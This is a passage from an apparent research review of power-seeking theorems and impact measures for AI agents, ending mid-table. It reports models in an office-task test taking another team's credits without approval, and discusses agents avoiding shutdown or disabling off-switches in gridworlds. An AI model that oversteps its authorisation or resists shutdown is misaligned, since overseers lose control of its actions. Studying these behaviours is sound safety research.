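Behavioural tests of power-seeking often check whether a model evades human control. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models had to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command instead. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions, and presents a test that more carefully separates this explanation from evasion of control.

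Researchers gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on a budget that was too small, and could take credits from another team without approval. They varied whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it helped and whether the official procedure could succeed. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

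| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 17.6% |
| Allowed and useful | Works | 8.1% |
| Allowed but useless | Works | 0.5% |

The last row resembles the case of the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grids, but here the models almost always ignored the shortcut they didn't need. One difference is that the key was visible on the map from the start, whereas the office-task prompts never mentioned the shortcut. This difference fits the view that the key was a distraction.

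Blocking the official procedure made a large difference, but telling the models that success was critical made none. In the 83 cases where the transcripts supported the judgement that a model had taken a shortcut, it had usually tried the official procedure first. For instance, when the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Taking the credits breaks a rule, but it isn't seeking power in the strict sense, because the agent took what its task needed. The test would be less likely to reveal a more general preference, since the tasks were short and the agents had no later goals to save anything for.

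## What follows for the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking

An agent can move towards powerful states most of the time without having any preference for power. At the junction in the six-state maze, it can go left to one dead end, L, or right, through the hub, to three others, X, Y and Z. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the four dead ends, a perfect agent goes right in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues turned this kind of count into theorems about which actions are best for most goals. The theorems don't depend on what any network has learned, so they would still hold if a network were found to have a general representation of power. But such a finding could matter a great deal for arguments that use the theorems to predict how trained agents will behave.

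### Counting goals at the junction

Suppose the four dead ends carry rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the junction and the hub carry none. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will settle at the dead end with the 0.9 reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the dead ends. The 0.9 is at L in six of them, so the agent goes left in those six and right in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues treat each rearrangement of the rewards as a vote for one direction. Their proof pairs each vote for left with a vote for right. If an arrangement sends the agent left, swapping the rewards of L and X moves the highest reward to X, so the agent goes right. No two left votes turn into the same right vote, so right gets at least as many votes as left, whatever the four rewards are. The full theorem covers rearrangements of the rewards of all six states. If those six rewards are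 all different, right gets 432 votes, left gets 144, and waiting at the junction forever gets 144.

The swap relies on a symmetry. After we rename some states, the agent must be able to do everything on the right that it can do on the left. If the agent cares only about the long run, just the places where it can settle have to match, and the maze meets this condition. Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds at every discount factor, but it doesn't cover the maze, because L is one step from the junction and the other dead ends are two steps away. An agent that cares only about the next step would compare L with the hub and be as likely to go left as right. If the way to L also led through an intermediate cell, the match would be exact. Chance can also break the symmetry. If one move in ten from the hub led to the wrong dead end, the agent could be certain of ending up at L but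 not at X, so the right side would no longer contain an exact copy of the left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet.

They reach their conclusion about shutdown by the same kind of count. Designers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, like L. If the agent can instead remain in any of several other states, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a nearby ghost ends the game in one fixed state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions over those states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

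"Most goals" here means most reward functions, including ones nobody would ever use. If the goal is L in 90% of episodes, a perfect agent goes left 90% of the time, even though three of the four goals favour going right. Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers this way of counting a central weakness, which he calls designer neutrality. People choose an AI's training goals with some judgement, and we want to know what will happen given those choices. Choosing good goals may be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

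### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent needs to be retargetable, not optimal. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose that for every setting that leads to the smaller set, n different rearrangements of that setting lead to the larger set, and no two starting settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. At the junction, one can swap the reward of L with that of X, Y or Z, so n is 3. This gives the three-to-one ratio, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only that right gets at least as many votes as left.

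The definition of retargetability covers more than agents that maximize utility. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple), an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable away from death. An agent that picks an outcome at random also qualifies, as does one that has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only when the setting is 1. An agent that runs into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable. The random agent survives two times out of three without aiming at anything, so "tends to seek power" implies little about what an agent is trying to achieve.

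The results also depend on what the setting controls. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If settings assign a value to each move, four fifths of those that rank a single move highest lead to death. If they assign values to final outcomes, most favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes both more worrying and more useful.

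How much a change of reward can redirect an agent also depends on the agent's skill. DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could send it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because an agent that has explored more outcomes can learn to pursue more of them.

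In most of their examples, the setting goes into the training process, and each new reward function produces a new policy. A goal-conditioned agent takes the setting as an input, so its user can retarget it between episodes without changing any weights. It is retargetable by design, at least among the goals it can reach. Suppose a half-trained agent has learned the way to X but goes left whenever its goal is L, Y or Z, which is three quarters of its goals. With full training it would go right for X, Y and Z, but only because it had learned the routes to Y and Z. This improvement doesn't require the network to average over goals. Even a table with a separate route for each goal would be retargetable, so evidence of a general representation of power would not affect this argument.

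### Serving a goal and seeking power

An agent that turns right at the junction because its goal is X is doing what its user asked. Evidence of a drive for power would come from its behavior under other goals. The table compares three agents at the junction, all of which can reach every dead end.

| Goal | Serves only its goal | Uses power to break ties | Seeks power at the goal's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
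| X, Y or Z | Right | Right | Right |
| L | Left | Left | Right |
| Either L or X, with no hurry | Either way | Right | Right |

If the four dead ends are equally common goals, the agents in the first two columns both go right 75% of the time. An experimenter who measured only how often an agent moved towards power couldn't tell them apart, and might take the 75% as a sign that both have a drive for power. The theorems describe the agent in the first column. They imply that the agent in the last column is not optimal, since it fails whenever its goal is L.

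Training on L as one of the goals penalises an agent that seeks power at its goal's expense. But an agent that uses a preference for power only to choose between options that serve its goal equally well loses no reward, so that preference could remain after training.

Power-seeking that serves a goal can still be dangerous. If a user gives an agent a goal that is easier to reach with other people's resources, or with nobody able to stop it, the agent has a reason to take those resources or prevent people from stopping it. Bostrom's argument depends only on agents having such reasons. If an agent seeks power only to serve its goal, the user can remove the reason by changing the goal, whereas a drive for power would persist under the new goal.

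### Goals compatible with training

The theorems above let the reward function vary freely, but training shapes what an agent learns to pursue and might rule out the goals that lead to power-seeking. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one reward function from this set, with every member equally likely.

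The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives its reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose it can easily reach nine such states. A reward function that still favours shutdown must give it a higher reward than any of the nine. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of them produces a reward function that favours carrying on. So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least nine favour avoiding it. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

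A state counts only if the agent expects more than one discounted visit's worth of reward from it, so the number of states that count depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in a state, that state counts when it is up to 22 steps away. If γ is 0.5, it counts only when it is one step away.

The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. Many designers give their agents a small penalty at each step, as Brown and Young did in their mazes of coloured shapes. An agent that expects only penalties does best by shutting down, because that ends them.

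A more serious limitation is that the agent may be unable to reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. Training then doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach, so any rearrangement of those rewards is compatible with training. Within the new region, the count is the same as for an untrained agent. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption that training states are unreachable among those they would like to relax, along with the uniform draw.

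The compatible set must be different for a goal-conditioned agent, because no fixed set of rewards for places makes it strictly best to go to L when the instruction is L and to X when the instruction is X. What the agent has learned to pursue must therefore depend on its instruction. This rules out a strong, constant preference for power in the situations training covered, but not a preference that only breaks ties or one that appears only in new situations. The designers could also include shutdown among the training goals. The shutdown theorem would then no longer apply, because it assumes the agent has never been in the shutdown state.

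### Does a trained network have a reward function?

Turner had already argued that training with rewards need not produce a network that pursues reward. In Turner and Tadepalli's summary, rewards modify the network and so affect how it generalises, but they don't ensure that it will keep optimising the reward in new situations. In a discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result, Turner objected both to the idea that networks represent and optimise a reward function and to the uniform draw.

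Turner's evidence came from mazes in which the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. A reward function compatible with that training can reward anything outside the training mazes, including a visit to the bottom left square. The vast majority of these functions would send the agent neither to the cheese nor to the top right corner. Yet the trained agent tended to go to the corner and then look for the cheese, which would be very unlikely if its reward function were drawn uniformly from the compatible ones. Turner had predicted roughly this behavior, on the theory that networks develop motivations linked to whatever obviously accompanied reward.

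The authors replied that by a learned goal they meant something broad, such as an implicit representation of features the agent favours, rather than an explicit reward function inside the network. They agreed that the compatible set can't predict most of what an agent will do in new situations, but argued that it can still predict power-seeking because so many different goals favour it. They also expected the motivations Turner described to produce some power-seeking, since those motivations favour things that went with reward in training. Another participant pointed out that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that appears nowhere inside it.

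These replies address the question of representation, but they don't defend the assumption of a uniform draw. If that assumption leads to a wrong prediction about cheese, we have little reason to trust what it implies about shutdown. The chest experiment is also hard to reconcile with it. All ten of Langosco and colleagues' training runs produced agents that collected surplus keys, when ten independent draws from an enormous set of reward functions should have produced ten different habits. Turner accepted that power-seeking would follow from the assumptions but doubted that they were probable.

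Evidence that agents learn a representation of power would strengthen the case for power-seeking, because the argument could then drop the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly at random. Training can attach value to power only if the network computes something that tracks power, and finding such a representation would show that it does. If careful probes found none, a general drive for power would look less likely.

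### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

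Thorstad adds that the argument for existential risk needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He objects that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI agents to nation states, which may seek power and still care at least modestly about people in other countries.

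The argument that competing values restrain power-seeking is weaker for the standard goal-conditioned agent, because it has only one goal at a time and no reason to stop unless its reward provides one. Delay matters more, since discounting already penalises detours for wood that the goal doesn't need.

Language models have absorbed many human values, and Thorstad thinks this makes extreme mistakes less likely. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. He also argues that a language model is unlikely to hoard keys instead of opening chests, because it can explain why that would be wrong. This evidence is weak, because a good explanation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested picked up useless keys in some mazes.

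Even if power is useful for most goals, finding that an agent's network represents power wouldn't show that the agent pursues it. Interventions would establish this for a particular agent if they showed it seeking power when its goal didn't call for it. Neither finding would show whether the agent sought enough power to endanger anyone.

### Do the counts matter to the agent?

Thorstad's most original objection is that facts about rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, without considering how many others it might have had. He compares an agent that favours shutdown to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail, murder and other crimes to the person's options, most rearrangements of their values would favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad concludes that we learn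 little from counting rearrangements unless training could easily have produced the other values.

For a goal-conditioned agent, the rearrangements actually occur in training. Its designers assign it L in some episodes and X, Y or Z in others, and all of these episodes shape the same weights. The counts could therefore leave a trace in the network, and a representation of power averaged over the training goals would be that trace. Evidence of such a representation would strengthen the argument most for this kind of agent, but only if the representation affected the agent's choices. Otherwise it would be as inert as Thorstad says the counts are.

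Such a representation would clearly be useful to the delayed-goal networks proposed earlier, because until their goal arrives they have no more information about it than the theorist who counts votes at the junction.

Thorstad also shows that the result of counting states is easy to change. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so one could make agents safe by telling them about it. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then one can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

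The same problem affects any average over a list of goals. If the designers of the maze split L into ten rooms and made each room a goal, most goals would lie to the left. A representation learned from those goals might rate the left side as more powerful, even though the split added nothing of interest. Evidence from the network could partly answer this objection by showing which states the agent treats as different. If a probe found that the agent treated ten nearly identical rooms as one, researchers could count the distinctions the agent makes instead of those the maze's designers made.

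### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities come from an unknown process that treats all outcomes alike. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the wider position expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

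Staying alive usually adds options without removing any, because a living agent can do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died. Free information does too, because the agent can always ignore it. But most real choices add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict all of these choices.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that accepts every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, because that guarantees success, while boosting a good one gives a 92% chance. An agent that wants a single outcome should boost it, because that gives a 25% chance of success, while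 ruling out another outcome gives 11%. Which option gives more power therefore depends on whether agents tend to accept many outcomes or only a few.

The goals of a goal-conditioned agent are often known. A goal such as "be in this cell" makes the agent hard to please, and if all its goals are of this type, boosting one outcome gives more power on average. Goals such as "stay out of this cell" would reverse the ranking. Once the goal distribution is specified, every option has an average power, so all the options can be ranked. If an agent used a representation of power learned from its training goals, this would strengthen predictions about it in cases that Tarsney's general argument doesn't settle. Those predictions would hold only as long as the agent kept using an average suited to those goals, and they might fail for an agent trained on a different mixture of goals.

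Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and coming close to it is nearly as good. An agent might still decline to pursue it because of the risk. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal without seeking absolute power, and no chance if it tries and fails. It should try only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed, whereas an agent with a 5% chance of reaching its goal needs only a better than 5% chance of success. Tarsney expects the exception to matter if future AI systems have a realistic chance of gaining such power, and to matter little if each system is one of many with similar power.

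Evidence of a learned representation of power would not affect this exception. Near-absolute power is useful for each goal taken separately, so an agent can see its value by considering only its own goal.

Even absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't give way. A network's representation of its own options wouldn't show whether the agent was in such a contest.

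### Biases without guarantees

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. For a single choice between two actions, we could predict nothing, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When the agent has more than two actions, or will face later choices, Gallow finds that it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later.

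He illustrates the bias towards later choices with a game in which the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are five prizes and no penalty for waiting, an agent with random desires will like the first prize best only one time in five, so it will probably wait. This is the same reasoning as at the junction. But the bias can favour a dangerous option over a safe one. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play, despite a one in six chance of death.

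The bias against chance is modest. In Gallow's illustration, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias can also counteract the bias towards later choices. An action that opens up many possibilities belongs to more plans, which makes it more likely, but the results of those plans tend to be less predictable, which makes it less likely. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case at hand.

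The bias towards keeping one's desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list, since an agent with new desires will probably choose something its present desires rank lower. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A typical goal-conditioned agent gets no practice at preserving its goal, because the goal changes between episodes and nothing the agent does in one episode can prevent the change.

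A learned representation of power would not change Gallow's three biases, which follow from the desires an agent might have and the choices it faces. It could give a separate reason to expect power-seeking if the agent had come to want power itself, because its desires would then no longer be a random sample. Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems want, and one of his examples would make a good test. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources, and stopping to collect them would delay the milk. If an agent trained on thousands of errands stopped to collect them anyway, when it could have gone straight to the shop, the theorems about optimal policies would not explain why.

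## What follows for impact measures built on auxiliary goals

A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room will break a vase in its path if going around takes longer. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. An impact measure is a more general penalty, based on how much an agent's actions change what it could achieve. Three well-known measures use auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. The agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them and loses reward if its actions change the estimates. For example, if one auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase, the agent loses reward for breaking the vase.

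Designers who don't know what an agent might damage often pick the auxiliary goals at random. This helps only if actions that spoil one goal tend to spoil many others. A general representation of power would depend on the same pattern, so tests of these impact measures also give some evidence about whether the pattern exists for a network to learn.

### Three formulas

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent can get from state x to state y as

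R(x; y) = the average of γᴺ under the best policy for reaching y,

where N is the number of steps the trip takes. The score is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Their penalty, *relative reachability*, compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

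Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions and called their method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary reward if it took action a now and then followed the best policy for that reward. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

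R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)],

where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The bottom line of the fraction cancels the units in which the auxiliary rewards happen to be written.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, pay the agent a bonus instead. They imagine that it will get a second, unknown task after the current one and must start from wherever it left things. If the agent needs n steps to reach a goal from its own state and would need n′ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is

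β × D × the average over goals of γ^max(n, n′),

where β is a weight and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of n and n′, the agent earns nothing extra for being closer to a goal than the baseline is. In a world without chance, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

| Measure | Auxiliary goals | Baseline | Do gains cost anything? |
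|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state | Doing nothing since the start, or for the latest step only | No |
| AUP | Any reward functions, often random | Doing nothing for the latest step | Yes |
| Future tasks | Every state, or a sample | Doing nothing since the start | No |

In the six-state maze, suppose the agent is at the junction, the baseline is to wait there, and the auxiliary goals are the four dead ends. Each goal scores 1 while the agent can still reach it and 0 afterwards. Going left to L rules out X, Y and Z, so the penalty is 3/4. Going right to the hub rules out only L, so the penalty is 1/4. If the designers found one step later that they had given the agent the wrong goal, they could still send it to any of three dead ends from the hub, but they couldn't send it anywhere else from L.

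With only one auxiliary goal, chosen at random, the penalty ranks the two moves correctly three times in four. It reverses the order if the goal is L, because going left then carries no penalty and going right carries a penalty of 1.

The penalty equals the loss of power here, but not always. Suppose another action permanently closed L and opened a new dead end, W. With all five dead ends as auxiliary goals, the agent could reach four of them both before and after, so its power would be unchanged. Relative reachability would still give a penalty of 1/5 for the loss of L, and AUP, averaged over the five goals, would give 2/5 because it also counts the gain of W. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment because an agent could destroy one thing and make up for it with another. A network that represented only the agent's average power therefore couldn't be used to compute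 these penalties, which need a separate value for each goal.

An average would be enough for a slightly different problem. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes side-effect avoidance as a game in which a human tells the AI its objective only after some delay. Until then, the AI should maximize its expected performance over the plausible objectives. The delayed-goal networks proposed earlier are in this situation, and they do have a reason to compute power. Such an agent would be indifferent to swapping L for W if both were equally likely to be its objective.

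### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline can itself create bad incentives. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would become unreachable once the person ate it. Using what would have happened without the agent as the baseline removes this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

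That second baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would soon be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. After receiving its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. AUP avoids this problem by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalizes the rescue only once.

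A step-by-step baseline has the opposite weakness. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so its destruction has become the default. Researchers correct for this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once after the action and once after the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found a case where this correction fails. An agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Measuring from the start of the episode gives the agent a reason to close the door, but can also give it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

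Doing nothing may not be safe. A car on a winding road would crash if the driver did nothing, so a penalty that compares each step with doing nothing wouldn't penalize the driver for spilling coffee. Some environments also don't let the agent do nothing. The agent in the maze can't wait at the hub, for instance, so AUP's baseline is undefined there.

Whether to penalise gains as well as losses is a separate choice, and it matters most for shutdown. Suppose an agent's operators are about to switch it off. If it disables the switch, it becomes better able to achieve almost every auxiliary goal than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this, but AUP does because it also penalises gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

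### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of these penalties in five gridworlds. The AUP agents used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agents planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the environment.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
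| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability used a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start, which explains its failure with the vase. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five tests if it had used AUP's baseline and penalized gains. The comparison therefore mostly reflects differences in the baseline and the treatment of gains, and provides little evidence that random rewards are better auxiliary goals than states.

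A version of AUP without a model of the environment failed the off-switch test because it underestimated the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect γ/(1 − γ). The difference is only 1, although with γ = 0.996 the agent loses about 250 if it is switched off. The difference is so small because the value of doing nothing is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. To measure the full effect, the agent has to simulate doing nothing for several steps.

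The penalty also needs the right weight, λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces all the auxiliary values to zero, so the agent earns 1 for the goal and incurs a penalty of λ. With λ at 0.67, finishing still gives the agent a net gain, but with λ above 1 it never finishes.

Turner and colleagues then reduced the number of auxiliary rewards and found that, in the crate world, five random ones were enough to discourage side effects. They take this as a sign that values are correlated across reward functions, because otherwise they would expect to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that worked.

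A simpler calculation shows why five random rewards might be enough. Suppose the agent can eventually settle in any of 30 states, and pushing the crate into the corner leaves only 10 of them. A random reward has a two-in-three chance of having its best state among the 20 lost ones, in which case the push lowers its value. The chance that the push lowers the value of at least one of five random rewards is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or 99.6%. The crate's position matters to so many random rewards because each is defined over whole states, which include the crate's position. Goals people care about usually concern only a few features of the world, so they might overlap much less.

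### A single auxiliary reward in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and cautioned that AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that the agent can easily wreck but that don't affect its reward. SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with what they would have been without the agent.

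SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, but *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to compress each screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could obtain, and 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the AUP penalty.

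| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Preserving value for a single reward prevented between a quarter and almost three quarters of the side effects. This is surprising because the reward was not specific to green cells, and nobody had told the agent what to protect.

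The reward was only loosely random, however. A network that compresses a screen into one number has to capture something that varies a lot between screens, and living patterns make up much of their content. Turner and colleagues also tried using a random weighting of the pixels as the auxiliary reward. This removed 48% of the side effects in the task with yellow cells, but only slightly reduced them in the other three. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the compression.

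A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells better than AUP did in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But the agent earned less reward in those tasks, and usually none in the task with yellow cells. AUP's advantage was that it gave only a small penalty for changes the agent could undo, such as moving a crate that it could later put back.

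Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels, usually eight at a time. In a separate comparison on the easiest task, they generated a new level for every episode. Even with the worst AUP setting in that comparison, the agent caused fewer side effects than an agent with no penalty.

Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with fewer, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra rewards had helped in the gridworlds. This comparison seems to reveal little about the value of having many different goals. It used the default setup, in which the screen summary is a single number, so each additional reward would have been the same summary, at most rescaled. The agent would have gained more value networks to train, each with its own errors, but no new goals.

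### How one goal could stand in for many

Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable values are heavily correlated across reward functions. If wrecking a pattern lowers the attainable value for most rewards, it will probably lower the value for whichever reward the designers picked. They suggest the same correlation could explain why Schaul and colleagues' network learned regularities across goals.

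A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of this correlation. Suppose an action changes the attainable value of goal i by

Dᵢ = C + Eᵢ,

where C is the same for every goal and the remainders Eᵢ are independent of each other and of C. All the changes have equal variance, and any two of them have correlation ρ, so C accounts for a share ρ of the variance. If we average the changes for N goals, C stays the same, but the remainders partly cancel. The average then has a correlation with C of

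√( ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) ).

Designers care less about C than about the goal they want to protect, which probably isn't among the auxiliary goals. The correlation with such a goal is the correlation with C multiplied by √ρ, so it is lower still.

| Correlation of the average with | 1 auxiliary goal | 10 auxiliary goals | 100 auxiliary goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common part, ρ = 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
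| A goal outside the set, ρ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The common part, ρ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| A goal outside the set, ρ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

These numbers are illustrative. If ρ is 0.8, one auxiliary goal is nearly as good as a hundred. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred goals measure the common part accurately, but that part is only weakly correlated with the goal that matters. Adding more random goals can't fix this, because the correlation with an outside goal never exceeds √ρ.

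Real goals may not fit the model. If waiting, going left and going right count equally at the junction, the changes for X, Y and Z are perfectly correlated with each other, but each has a correlation of −0.5 with the change for L. The average over all pairs is 0.25. A goal like L, which remains achievable when the others are lost, is the kind that makes a single-goal penalty misleading.

None of these papers reports a measured correlation between the values for different goals. The five random rewards in the crate world and the single reward in SafeLife are indirect evidence, and Turner's thesis leaves open whether the best values for a wide range of rewards are correlated. The correlation would be easy to measure with an all-goals network such as LEO. An experimenter could take many pairs of actions, record how the choice between them changes the value for each goal, and correlate the changes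 across goals. She should leave out actions that end the episode, since those reduce every value to zero and would make goals look more alike than they are. She should also compare the result with the correlation between exact values in a small world, because the network's goals share features, so an error in one feature affects many goals at once.

The result would also bear on the main hypothesis. If the correlation is high, a single number for each state captures most of what changes from goal to goal, and a network with limited capacity could save space by encoding it. If the correlation is low, a state's average power gives little information about any particular goal, so encoding it would help the network less.

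### Could a learned critic supply the values?

Exact relative reachability requires a score for every pair of states, which is a trillion scores in a world with a million states. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained a separate value network for each auxiliary reward. A goal-conditioned critic would be more practical because one network would cover all the goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested such a critic in their work on future tasks, using Schaul and colleagues' design. One small network turned the starting state into five numbers, another did the same for the goal, and the critic combined the two lists into a value. At each step, they trained it on ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. They compared it with exact values in gridworlds where the agent could break a vase or get boxes permanently stuck. The table gives the average number of side effects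 per episode.

| | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
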